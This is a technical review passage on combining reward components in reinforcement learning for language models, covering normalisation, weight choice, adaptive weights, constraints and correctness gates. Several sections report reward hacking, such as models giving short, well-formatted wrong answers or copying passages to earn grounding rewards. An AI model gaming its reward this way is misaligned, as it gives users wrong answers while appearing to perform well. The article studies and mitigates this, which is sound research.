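Most of these rewards were simple yes-or-no checks, unlike the shop's. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) tested separate normalisation on scores closer to those used in RAG. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model at Apple to describe images. LLM judges scored each description on the share of its claims that were correct, the share of a reference description it covered and the quality of its writing. With equal weights and separate normalisation, the model's score on a benchmark of correctness and completeness rose from 43.3 to 52.0. When the researchers added the three scores before normalising,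 it instead fell to 38.0, and the model also did worse than before training on two other benchmarks.

In *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, Liu and colleagues (a different team) have already applied GDPO to RAG, using it to train the parallel-search models described earlier.

### When a smaller weight changes almost nothing

Normalising each component separately gives them equal spread before the weights are applied, but a stated weight may still not produce the intended behaviour. The NVIDIA team tested this with DeepSeek-R1 7B. They kept the weight for correctness at 1 and lowered the weight for length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, expecting answers to become longer but more often correct.

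Lowering the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points with either algorithm. The share clearly increased only at 0.25. Staying under 4,000 tokens is much easier than solving competition problems. In the runs with equal weights, both algorithms reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. With a smaller weight, the shorter of two equally correct answers still scores higher, and the model can earn the length reward long before it learns to solve more problems.

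GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's total rewards, which can cancel a stated weight. If every answer in a group is wrong, only the length reward varies. The total is then the length score times its weight, so the division removes the weight. If training keeps such groups, a weight of 0.25 pushes the model towards short answers as hard as a weight of 1.

The team therefore tried a conditioned reward, which pays for the easy quality only once the hard one is present:

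length reward = 1 if the answer is correct and within the limit, otherwise 0

In general, a component counts only if another reaches a chosen threshold. Groups without a correct answer now earn no length reward. Correctness fell slightly early in training and then recovered.

With GDPO, the conditioned reward raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%. The share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. GRPO gained less from the change. Its AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but it didn't improve on the other four question sets, and 29.2% of its AIME answers were too long. The weights also worked more predictably with the conditioned reward, as lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

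### The three support answers, standardised

Suppose the shop keeps its weights but standardises each component within the group before adding them. The judge's scores of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.80, for example, have a mean of 0.733 and a standard deviation of 0.094, so they become +0.71, −1.41 and +0.71.

| Component | Weight | Answer A (correct) | Answer B (copied) | Answer C (pleasing, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
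| LLM judge | 0.35 | +0.71 | −1.41 | +0.71 |
| Faithfulness | 0.25 | 0 | +1.22 | −1.22 |
| Context recall | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted thumbs-up | 0.15 | −0.71 | −0.71 | +1.41 |
| Latency | −0.10 | +1.37 | −0.98 | −0.39 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.00** | **−0.20** | **+0.19** |

Answer B drops from first place to last, and Answer C, which falsely promises a refund, now ranks first, even though the weights are the same. Standardisation more than doubles the judge's influence relative to faithfulness, and the judge gives B its lowest score. Training now discourages the copied passage (B), has little effect on the correct answer (A) and reinforces the wrong one (C). Removing the latency penalty would have put A first in the original sum, but now C would still win, by 0.15 to 0.14.

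Equal spread hasn't given the components the influence that their weights suggest, either. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, give the covariance between a standardised component k and the weighted total as

wₖ + Σ wⱼρⱼₖ

where the sum runs over the other components and ρⱼₖ is each one's correlation with component k. For faithfulness this is 0.25 − 0.30 − 0.13 + 0.02 = −0.16. The negative terms come from the judge and the predicted thumbs-up, which both favour the answer with the least support. Faithfulness has a stated weight of +0.25, but the more faithful of these answers get the lower totals.

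Positive correlations have the opposite effect, because the total counts twice whatever two components share. In their tool-calling experiments, Olaleye and colleagues gave rewards for format, length and structure only when accuracy was positive, so these rewards rose and fell together. They estimated that the overlap between rewards would account for 34% of the variance of a standardised sum with two rewards and 57% with four.

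Their correction transforms the advantages so that the components are uncorrelated before the weights apply. Compared with GDPO, it raised the training reward by almost 4% with three or four rewards, but accuracy on held-out tasks was slightly lower. The method can also reverse a reward. With two rewards weighted a and b, where a is larger, the effective weight of the second becomes negative when their correlation exceeds

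2ab / (a² + b²)

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics experiment with these weights and a correlation of about 0.98, the model learned to avoid the correct format, and its format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

Whether any correction is needed depends on what the developer means by a weight. Olaleye and colleagues point out that if weights apply to the raw scores, adding the scores before normalising, as GRPO does, already follows them. If the shop chose its weights as exchange rates, so that four extra seconds offset 0.16 of faithfulness, standardising each score first changes those rates, because it divides each weight by a standard deviation that differs from question to question. If the three answers had taken 5.0, 5.2 and 5.5 seconds instead of 6, 2 and 3, each extra second would lower the total reward by about eight times as much. But if the shop meant 0.35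 to be the judge's share of influence, the raw sum doesn't give the judge that share.

### Small differences become large ones

GRPO magnifies a judge's random errors when the judge's score is the whole reward. Normalising each component separately has the same effect in a composite reward, even when other components differ widely between answers. Suppose the judge gives one of eight answers 0.79 by chance and the others 0.80. After standardisation and weighting, that answer's judge component is 1.06 lower than the others'. If half the answers in that group have a faithfulness of 1.00 and half 0.75, the gap between the halves on the faithfulness component is only 0.50. In the raw weighted sum, the judge's error would have lowered the reward by 0.0035, and the lower faithfulness would have lowered it by 0.0625.

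Olaleye and colleagues note that this matters mainly for continuous scores like the shop's. With yes-or-no rewards and four answers per question, the standard deviation is always 0.50 or 0.58 unless all four score the same. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves, though only for a single reward, that when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the minimum error in the estimated update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, other things being equal. Questions whose answers get nearly the same reward therefore produce the least reliable updates.

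Normalisation can distort even an accurate score. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events, using scoring rules that give the highest average reward for honest probabilities. Standardising the reward made the forecasts too extreme but barely changed how often the model picked the right outcome.

A component that nearly every answer satisfies poses a related problem in larger groups. Suppose 15 of 16 answers have the right format and 8 are correct, including the one with the wrong format. With equal weights, GRPO gives that answer the same advantage as a wrong answer in the right format, because both have a total reward of 1. With separate normalisation, the format error is so rare that the answer gets an advantage of −3.87 for format. Its total advantage is then −2.87, compared with −0.74 for the wrong answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's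 Mastered*, illustrate the same reversal with continuous scores. They reduce a component's weight as its average approaches the maximum, and *SAW* (2026) also changes weights during training. *GD²PO* (2026) instead filters out answers whose component advantages conflict, and reports higher tool-calling accuracy than GDPO.

### Four failed runs

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports that separate normalisation failed in a system much like those used for RAG. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent with five reward components: word overlap with the reference answer, grounding in the retrieved text, cost, redundancy and an action penalty. The best earlier version added them into one reward that credited good behaviour only in proportion to correctness. Verma then standardised each component separately and called this Group-Decomposed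 Policy Optimization (GDPO), stressing that it differs from NVIDIA's method with the same abbreviation.

None of the four versions beat the earlier one. The first failed, the second was unstable, the third ran out of memory at about step 213 without having learned anything, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250. Verma blames correlations between the components. An agent that searches well tends to find better support but also to incur higher costs, so the separate signals conflict.

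This explanation is incomplete, because the same conflicts exist in an ordinary sum. Verma also mentions dilution, which is more specific to separate normalisation. The formula from Ichihara and colleagues gives each of five uncorrelated, equally weighted components a correlation of only 0.45 with the advantage. Correctness then counts no more than redundancy, and a later section describes a proof that such equal treatment can fail.

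The runs are weak evidence against NVIDIA's method, because Verma gives no accuracy figures for them and the versions differed in more than their normalisation. The runs are more useful as a warning against standardising every component of a reward that already puts correctness first. Verma advises developers to keep rewarding secondary qualities only when the answer is correct, and to normalise a secondary component only if its variance overwhelms the main reward.

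## How weights are chosen

Normalisation changes how strongly a stated weight affects the composite reward, but developers still have to choose the weight. They use six methods, each of which tunes the weights to a different target.

| Method | Target |
|---|---|
| Setting weights by hand | The developers' priorities and their impression of trial runs |
| Searching | A held-out score |
| Fitting | People's choices between pairs of existing answers |
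| Following a schedule | The developers' guess about what a model should learn first |
| Adapting during training | The components' own averages, spread or progress |
| Setting constraints | A minimum or maximum for each component |

Any flaw in the target affects which weights are chosen. Suppose the shop tries many sets of weights and keeps the one whose model earns the largest share of thumbs-up clicks from customers. In the invented click data, Answer C gets 0.90 and Answer A gets 0.50, so the search would discard weights that favour the correct answer. It would keep those weights if employees checked the answers against the returns policy instead.

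### What a weighted sum cannot select

Some behaviours never earn the highest reward under a weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose a reward has two components, support from the passages and directness, and a model can behave in three ways. Quoting passages without answering scores (1, 0), answering directly without support scores (0, 1), and doing a little of both scores (0.45, 0.45). With a weight of w on support and 1 − w on directness, the rewards are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so one of the first two behaviours always earns more than the third. If the third scored (0.55, 0.55), it would earn the most for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

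A policy that uses each extreme half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which is higher than the balanced behaviour on both components. A dashboard of averages would show a balanced model, but half the customers would get quotations that don't answer their question and the other half would get unsupported claims. To select balanced answers, developers need a reward that isn't a plain sum. For example, if each answer's reward is the lower of its two scores, the balanced answer gets 0.45 and either extreme gets 0. The geometric mean in *RecaLLM*'s reward has the same effect.

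### Setting weights by hand

Most developers pick weights that reflect their priorities, train a model, read some of its answers and adjust the weights. He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025), in *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, did this for a search model with 3 billion parameters. They added three scores to the score for a correct answer: a thinking score for the quality of the reasoning, a sufficiency score for whether the model found enough information to derive the reference answer, and a reflection score for correcting a wrong answer. They tried four combinations of weights and got the best results with 0.6 for thinking and 0.3 for each of the others.

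A component's best weight doesn't show how much the component contributes. When He and colleagues removed the thinking score, exact match fell from 39.3% to 34.3%, averaged over four question sets. Removing the sufficiency score, which had half the weight, lowered exact match to 31.4%.

Hand-set weights can also leave a model worse than it was before training. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to drive in a simulation, with rewards for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping to the correct direction of traffic, and a mixture of progress and comfort. Before reinforcement learning, the model's overall driving score was 0.651. Training with equal weights lowered it to 0.490, because the car made faster progress but left the road more often. When the researchers gave staying on the road, the model's weakest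 point, a weight of 0.8, the score recovered only to 0.623.

### Searching against a held-out score

Developers can also search for weights, using a measured score instead of their impressions. In a grid search, they list a few values for each weight, train a model with every combination and keep the combination that does best on a held-out check. The number of training runs grows quickly with the number of weights. Only the ratios between weights matter in GRPO, so the shop could fix one of its five weights, but trying five values for each of the other four would still take 625 runs.

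Weights can be chosen with much less compute by rescoring a stored set of answers and picking the weights whose totals agree best with human ratings. But stored answers can't show how the policy will exploit the formula during training. Empty sentences such as "A film was made." became the most common sentences in one model's answers only after the model had trained on the faithfulness score.

The result of a search also depends on how long each run lasts. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, point out that components stop being useful at different points in training, so a fixed weighting is best only for a particular training duration. Weights that look best after 200 steps may reward a flaw that doesn't appear in the policy's outputs until step 400.

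Once developers use the held-out score to choose weights, it is no longer an independent test of those weights. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, warn that some earlier work searched for weights on the same benchmark it used for evaluation, which risks leaking the test data into the method. The shop would need one set of checked answers for the search and another for the final test. If the target is itself a component of the reward, giving that component all the weight is an obvious but useless solution to the search.

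### Fitting weights to human preferences

Developers can instead infer the weights from people's choices between pairs of answers. They minimise the loss used to train reward models, but adjust only the components' weights in the sum.

Suppose the shop's employees prefer Answer A to both B and C. Let j, f and t be the weights of the judge, faithfulness and predicted thumbs-up, and l the size of the latency penalty. Context recall is the same for all three answers and drops out, so A wins if

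0.20j > 0.25f + 0.40l and 0.25f > 0.40t + 0.30l

The existing components can rank the three answers correctly with faithfulness still weighted at 0.25 and the latency penalty still at 0.10, but the judge's weight has to exceed 0.51 and the weight of the predicted thumbs-up has to stay below about 0.08.

But the weights are fitted only to the kinds of answers that people compared. With a weight of 0.52 for the judge, the model could still gain 0.0625 by deleting the correct sentence about the nine remaining days, unless the judge lowered its score by more than 0.12. The fit also reproduces the raters' mistakes. Raters who don't know the returns policy might prefer Answer C, and the fitted weights would then favour false promises.

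ENCORE avoids the fitting step by using only the spread of each component's ratings. Li and colleagues took 70,000 pairs of answers with human preferences about safety and had Llama 3 70B rate every answer on ten rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule they computed the entropy

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers that received a particular rating and the sum runs over all ratings. Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the answer that people had preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93 on the combined data. Each rule therefore gets the weight

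wₖ = exp(−Hₖ/2) / Σ exp(−Hⱼ/2)

On the safety questions in RewardBench, a test of reward models, scoring answers with these weights identified the better one 88.5% of the time. Accuracy was 85.5% with equal weights, 84.2% with random weights and 86.0% with weights from a trained network. Most of the improvement over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. On three others, it changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. With a different starting model, accuracy was 83.1% with these weights and 77.7% with equal weights.

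A low-entropy score isn't necessarily accurate. A rule that gives every answer the same rating has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, even though it can't distinguish between any two answers. A yes-or-no rule that passes every preferred answer and fails every rejected one splits its ratings evenly, so it has the highest entropy a yes-or-no rule can have. Li and colleagues prove that fitting gives a high-entropy rule almost no weight, but this result comes from their assumption that the rule doesn't rate correct answers higher than incorrect ones, not from its entropy.

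Entropy is also hard to compare between components with different scales. A yes-or-no check with random results has an entropy of 0.69, and a score with ten equally common values has an entropy of 2.30. ENCORE's formula would give the random check more than twice the weight of the ten-value score, however accurate the score. The ten safety rules had similar ratings from the same model, so this problem may not have arisen there. It would arise if the shop applied the formula to its judge's grade, fraction of supported claims and response time.

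### Fixed schedules

A schedule changes the weights over the course of training, according to a plan made in advance. He and colleagues feared that their model would learn to satisfy the auxiliary scores and neglect the answer, so they reduce those scores' influence late in training. The reward at step t of a run with T steps is

R = answer + aₜ(0.6 thinking + 0.3 sufficiency + 0.3 reflection)

aₜ = 1 / (1 + exp((t − 0.9T)/10))

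In a run of 200 steps, aₜ is almost exactly 1 at step 100, 0.88 at step 160, 0.50 at step 180 and 0.12 at the end. The drop always takes about 40 steps, because the 10 in the formula doesn't depend on T. In a run of only 50 steps, aₜ would still be 0.38 at the end, so a developer who changes the length of training should change the 10 as well. The formula above matches the paper's description of the schedule, but the paper's algorithm listing swaps t and T, which would keep the auxiliary scores near zero for almost all of the 200-step run.

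This schedule gave the best or second-best exact match on all four question sets. Constant weights came close, and a steady linear decline did worst, at 2.35 points lower on average. These differences could partly be due to chance, since the test sets had 500 questions or fewer. Filtering out questions the model always or never answers correctly mattered much more. Without this filter, exact match on one set was 18.8% instead of 41.0%.

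Developers also have to guess the right order, and successful systems use different ones. DeSA first trains only on recall and then, like this schedule, ends with the answer reward. VERITAS instead starts with correctness and phases in faithfulness later. A schedule also doesn't adjust if the model learns faster or slower than its developers expected.

### Weights that adapt during training

Adaptive methods measure the reward components during training and change their weights in response. *DORB* (2020), an early example, trains on one reward at each step. It chooses that reward with a bandit algorithm, which tries different options and favours those that have worked well. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) offers one method for developers who have preferences among the objectives and another for those who don't. *DVAO* (2026) adjusts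 the weights based on the variance of the rewards and has no settings to tune. Developers still have to decide which rewards to include.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *DRBO*, tested two simple rules. Both first put the rewards on a common scale. The "inverse" rule sets each weight in inverse proportion to the component's average reward, adjusted for how often the program has sampled it, so a weak component gets more weight. If two components had adjusted averages of 1.5 and 1.0, their weights would be 0.4 and 0.6. The "delta" rule gives more weight to components that have recently improved. It can therefore drop a weak component that has stopped improving, while the inverse rule can keep giving weight to one that can't improve.

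Chen and colleagues trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages with citations, and rewarded fluency, correctness and citation quality. On ASQA, Llama 3 8B's average over the three was 43.6 before training, 48.7 after training with equal weights, 49.2 with the inverse rule and 47.7 with the delta rule. Adapting the weights thus added at most half a point over equal weights. It helped more on eight kinds of online-shopping questions, where equal weights lowered the same model's average from 48.3 to 45.9 and the inverse rule raised it to 51.6.

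Both rules also accept preset weights, but these don't always work as expected. When the researchers changed the preset weights for fluency, correctness and citations from 1:1:1 to 1:2:3, fluency rose from 24.1 to 33.1 under the delta rule, even though it now had the lowest preset weight.

### Five steps in which accuracy collapsed

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, showed how fixed weights can fail within a few training steps. They trained Qwen3-4B on 10,000 mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards. The first was for a correct answer, and the second was for putting the reasoning and the answer in separate tagged blocks. The third depended on length, with full reward up to 2,800 tokens and none at 3,000, where the program cut the response off.

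Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The model had begun to write short, correctly formatted, wrong answers. Such an answer earns 2 points, one for format and one for length, whereas a correct answer that runs past the length limit before closing its tags earns only the 1 point for accuracy.

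Yuan and colleagues blame the sum of the three rewards, none of which was faulty on its own. Adding them gives the same total to very different combinations of scores. For example, a correct answer in the wrong format and an incorrect answer in the right format both earn 1 if neither earns the length reward. Once nearly all eight answers to a question are wrong, the group seldom contains a correct one for GRPO to reinforce, so the errors persist. By the end of training, average accuracy on three test sets had dropped from 55.9% to 37.5%.

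Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recomputes the weights during training from three signals. For component i, let μᵢ be a running average of its score, σᵢ its standard deviation, Δᵢ the latest change in the running average and μ̄ the mean of all components' averages. With the settings for mathematics, the signals are

shortfall = softplus(5(μ̄ − μᵢ))

volatility = 1 + σᵢ/μᵢ

progress = softplus(−5Δᵢ)

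where softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), a function that stays positive and grows with x. Shortfall is high for a component that lags behind the others, volatility for one whose scores vary a lot relative to their average, and the progress signal for one that is stagnating or getting worse. The program multiplies the three signals and scales the products so that the weights average 1.

Suppose the running averages are constant at 0.09 for accuracy and 0.94 for both format and length, close to their values at step 40. If all three scores are either 0 or 1, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.87 and each of the others about 0.07. A correct but overlong answer now gets a reward of 2.87, and a short wrong one gets only 0.13.

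AMRP reached an average accuracy of 60.7%, compared with 51.2% for the delta rule and 43.5% for the inverse rule. With AMRP, 70% of answers had the correct format, compared with 94% with equal weights. Removing any one of the three signals lowered accuracy to between 56% and 57%. Fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the others gave an accuracy of 45.9%. When Yuan and colleagues normalised each reward separately, AMRP raised accuracy from 52.5% to 57.2%.

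The comparison with the untrained model is less certain than it appears from these figures. Much of the gain came from AIME and a similar set, AMC, which have only 30 and 83 different problems, each repeated 32 times. On AIME, the improvement from 26.0% to 32.0% amounts to fewer than two problems. The main results come from single training runs, and the settings chosen for mathematics scored highest of the twelve the researchers tried on the same test questions.

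### Adaptive weights for cited answers

The same researchers also trained models to answer ASQA and ELI5 questions from three retrieved passages, rewarding correctness and citation quality. With equal weights, a model could earn the citation reward without answering the question, which is the same failure as Answer B. In one case, the answer was Rob Davies, and his name was in the passages. The model cited the right document but described the Department of Trade and Industry instead of naming him.

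The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The overall score is the average of the other four.

| Weights | ASQA correctness | ASQA citations | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.80 | 54.74 | 21.67 | 38.87 | 40.27 |
| Equal | 60.01 | 90.29 | 14.83 | 71.71 | 59.21 |
| Delta rule | 63.50 | 73.33 | 21.33 | 33.34 | 47.88 |
| Inverse rule | 56.47 | 88.11 | 49.67 | 70.14 | 66.10 |
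| AMRP | 66.10 | 93.80 | 65.33 | 76.98 | 75.56 |

AMRP raised the Llama model's overall score from 59.21 to 75.56, and more than three-quarters of that gain came from correctness on ELI5. This correctness score measures how many claims from the reference a checking model finds in the answer, and it more than quadrupled, from 14.83 to 65.33. With the same method, Qwen3-4B reached only 23.50, and the Llama 3 8B models that Chen and colleagues trained stayed below 19 on a similar measure. The Llama model may have learned to write much more complete answers, or just to satisfy the checking model. The published results don't show which, because the reward and the final test used the same measures and nobody rated the answers by hand. Qwen3-4B's overall score rose less, from 51.03 to 59.13, and was only 1.55 points above the inverse rule's.

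Yuan and colleagues caution that AMRP corrects imbalance between rewards but doesn't validate them. In the shop example, if latency becomes a speed score (1 minus latency), the averages over Answers A, B and C are 0.73 for the judge, 0.75 for faithfulness, 0.90 for recall, and 0.63 for both predicted thumbs-up and speed. AMRP would raise the weights of the last two because they lag. With equal weights that add up to 1, the false Answer C leads the correct Answer A by 0.09. One AMRP update, again assuming no recent change in the averages, would widen the lead to 0.15. AMRP raises the weight of a lagging score whether it is low because the model is doing badly or because the right answer disappoints customers.

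### Constraints

Developers often find it easier to name an acceptable level than a weight. The shop may not know whether faithfulness deserves 0.25 or 0.40, but it can decide that average faithfulness should be at least 0.85. With a constraint, training maximises a main reward r₀ while keeping the average of each constrained component rᵢ above its floor θᵢ. The program adds the components with weights μᵢ, called Lagrange multipliers, and updates each one regularly:

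R = r₀ + μ₁r₁ + μ₂r₂ + …

new μᵢ = max(0, μᵢ + η(θᵢ − average of rᵢ))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. If faithfulness has a multiplier of 0.25 and averages 0.75, an η of 0.2 raises the multiplier to 0.27. If the average later reaches 0.95, the multiplier drops by 0.02. *CAPO* (2026), which uses multipliers to choose prompts, notes that under suitable conditions a constraint the system meets with room to spare ends up with a multiplier of zero. A positive multiplier then identifies a limit that is holding the system back. In its tests, fixed penalties failed to keep prompts within their limits across different domains.

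Moskovitz and colleagues introduced constraints to composite rewards for language models to stop training on a component before it became harmful. They trained GPT-2, a small early model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how much a reply's wording overlapped with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. A held-out score, based on other measures of wording and variety, stood in for human ratings. When the researchers trained on either reward alone, this score rose at first and then fell. They call the reward value at which the score starts to fall that reward's proxy point.

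Proxy points are hard to find one at a time. When the researchers combined data from both sets of runs, the best pair of values differed from the two proxy points found separately, because the rewards were correlated. They found the pair either by fitting a surface to the results of several runs or by searching within a single run. Both methods require repeated access to the held-out score, so flaws in that score would produce flawed limits.

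A floor alone doesn't stop a component from passing its proxy point. Its multiplier drops to zero, but the component can keep rising as others improve. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore also tried ceilings and exact targets, which let training push a component back down when it gets too high.

Constraints can also limit spending and response time. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gives each spending budget its own multiplier, which rises when the share of attempts over budget exceeds a limit and falls when the share is below it. The shop could similarly require that at most 5% of answers take longer than 6 seconds, and would no longer have to decide how much faithfulness to give up to save a second.

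Girgis and colleagues used multipliers with GRPO. In the driving simulation, their method scored 0.774 overall, compared with 0.623 for the better hand-set weights. They also trained models on school mathematics problems, with brevity as the main reward and correctness, format and whole-number answers as constraints. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, answered 88.7% correctly, compared with 76.8% with NVIDIA's GDPO, though its answers were twice as long. The multipliers worked well only when the researchers normalised each component separately, and correctness dropped to 73.1% when they did not.

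Setting a constraint does not guarantee that the model will meet it. Girgis and colleagues required the car to stay on the road in 99% of cases, but it did so in 93% of the ordinary test scenes. If a floor is impossible to reach, its multiplier keeps growing until the constraint outweighs everything else, unless developers cap the multiplier. Developers also have to choose where to set the constraint. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) limits harmful answers in this way, and found that a looser limit made the model more helpful but less harmless. Its final limit, 1.495 on the scale of a learned cost model, is no easier to interpret than a weight.

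A policy can also meet a floor on a flawed component without improving its answers. For example, it can raise faithfulness above 0.85 by copying passages. But the multiplier starts to fall once the policy reaches the floor, whereas a fixed weight would keep rewarding further copying.

Floors on average scores don't guarantee balanced answers either. A policy that alternates between answers scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1) averages 0.5 on both components, which satisfies floors of 0.45. Girgis and colleagues instead count how many attempts break a rule. If the shop counted every answer with either score below 0.4 as a violation and allowed violations in at most 1% of cases, the balanced answer would pass and both extremes would fail.

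## When easy components crowd out correctness, and gates as a remedy

Weights and constraints still let a wrong answer earn reward for being fast or well supported. A gate prevents this by rewarding such qualities only when the answer is correct, as NVIDIA's conditioned length reward did. The argument for gates is based on training runs in which the total reward rose while the answers got worse, and on a proof that some summed rewards lead to this outcome from any starting point.

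### A search agent that earned more by answering worse

Before the four failed runs described earlier, Verma had trained the search agent with simpler rewards. At first the reward paid only for a correct final answer. Accuracy climbed until about step 2,000 and then levelled off below that of the smaller Search-R1. The model often answered from memory instead of searching, so Verma added four components for good search behaviour:

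R = F1 + w₁ grounding − w₂ cost − w₃ redundancy − w₄ action penalty

F1 again measures word overlap with the reference, and grounding compares the answer's words with the retrieved passages. Cost counts tool calls and turns, redundancy rises when queries repeat one another, and the action penalty applies to malformed calls.

The sum worked at first, and exact match on held-out questions averaged about 26.8% at step 500. By step 1,000 the training reward had reached about 0.50, but exact match had fallen to 19.9%. Grounding was about 88%, and the model made about one search per question. A model can earn the grounding reward and avoid most of the penalties by searching once and repeating what it finds, much as Answer B does, even if that doesn't answer the question.

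At step 1,302 training broke down, with outputs running into the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the breakdown recurred at step 1,416.

*QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes a similar failure in a medical search agent. A format score made up only a small part of the agent's reward, but it rose steadily while correctness fluctuated without improving. When the developers awarded the format score only for correct answers, the format and correctness scores both rose.

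### Verma's gate

Verma's remedy multiplies the four added components by a number that depends on F1:

R = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (w₁ grounding − w₂ cost − w₃ redundancy − w₄ action penalty)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The last column of the table shows what the added components contribute if the bracket equals 0.20, a value invented for illustration.

| F1 | Gate, F1 · σ(F1) | Contribution to the reward |
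|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.172 | 0.034 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.062 |
| 0.7 | 0.468 | 0.094 |
| 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.146 |

Verma reports that the hacking stopped, but this gate also switches off the penalties. An answer with an F1 of 0 earns nothing whether the agent searched once or twenty times, so the reward doesn't discourage extra searches on questions the agent can't answer. The weights also need a limit, because a correct answer would score below a wrong one if its penalties exceeded its grounding reward by more than 1.37.

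Verma prefers a smooth gate to a hard one, which is either open or shut, partly because a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable. GRPO doesn't need a differentiable reward, because it differentiates the policy's probabilities and treats the reward as a fixed number. A smooth gate does give some guidance for partly correct answers, however. *H²R* (2026) found a hard gate better in mathematics, where answers are simply right or wrong. Accuracy was 45.65% with a hard gate, 41.30% with a soft one and 39.13% with none. These percentages match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so the gates may differ by only a few questions.

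### What the ablations support

Verma also trained versions of the agent with parts of the method removed. With F1 as the only reward, the agent made many redundant tool calls without answering better. The run collapsed, and Verma stopped it at about step 600. The variant with a constant gate value did worst of the structural variants. Accuracy fluctuated in the variant without Clip-Cov, a technique that helps keep the policy's outputs varied.

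Verma attributes the collapse of the F1-only run to a lack of variety in the reward. When F1 no longer distinguishes between the answers in a group, no other component is left to guide training. This can happen, but rewarding only the final answer doesn't always lead to collapse. Search-R1 does the same and scores higher on average than Verma's agent, and Verma's first run, which rewarded only correctness, lasted well beyond step 600. The collapse probably depended on other details of the training.

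The evidence for the gate itself is mixed. In the ablation, the plain sum did worse than the gated reward but did not break down, which is hard to reconcile with the breakdown at step 1,302. The tests of individual components were unfinished. The run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, Verma paused the one without the cost penalty at about step 250, and the one without the redundancy penalty had not started.

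Verma worked alone with one or a few GPUs and openly reports conflicting measurements. Two evaluations of the same model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. That unexplained gap is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% blamed on reward hacking. In the main comparison, the agent averaged 28.2% on six datasets, compared with 33.9% for Search-R1. It beat Search-R1 on two of them, including TriviaQA, where it scored 61.1%. But Verma reports the same TriviaQA score for a run that changed only the description of the search tool, so the gate's contribution is unclear. Letting the agent take four turns per question raised accuracy by about 15 points on questions that require several searches, without changing the reward.

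### Why the easier behaviour wins

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues give a more general explanation. They consider a model that answers a question using one of three strategies and can earn two yes-or-no rewards, one for correctness and one for an easier quality such as brevity. The "easy" strategy always earns the easy reward but is correct only with probability η. The "careful" strategy earns both rewards with the same probability η. Otherwise, it misses the easy reward but is correct with probability ρ. The third strategy earns neither reward.

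| Strategy | Both rewards | Easy reward only | Correctness only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | η | 1 − η | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | η | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A rule for combining the rewards is symmetric if swapping the two scores leaves the total unchanged, as with an equally weighted sum. The theorem covers symmetric rules that give a higher total for one reward than for none, and never give a lower total for both than for one. Under these rules, if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average update drives the probability of the easy strategy towards 1, even if the careful strategy starts out much more likely.

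The proof compares the easy and careful strategies under the same random draw. If the draw gives both rewards, the strategies receive the same total. Otherwise, the easy strategy always receives one reward, while the careful strategy receives one only if it solves the problem. The easy strategy therefore never receives less and sometimes receives more. Because GRPO's advantage never falls when an answer's own reward rises, the easy strategy also has the higher average advantage. Both strategies beat the third, which dies out. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so once only two strategies remain, the easy one has a positive average advantage and the careful one a negative one. The easy strategy then becomes more common until it replaces the careful one.

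Under an equally weighted sum, even a very reliable careful strategy loses to the easy one. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the careful strategy is correct 91% of the time and the easy one 10%, but the easy one has the higher average total, 1.10 compared with 1.01. If the model starts with probabilities of 45% for the careful strategy and 5% for the easy one, the careful strategy gains at first because the model uses it more often, and a developer who stopped training then would see only the improvement. The easy strategy later overtakes it and reaches a probability of 99% after about 10,000 updates.

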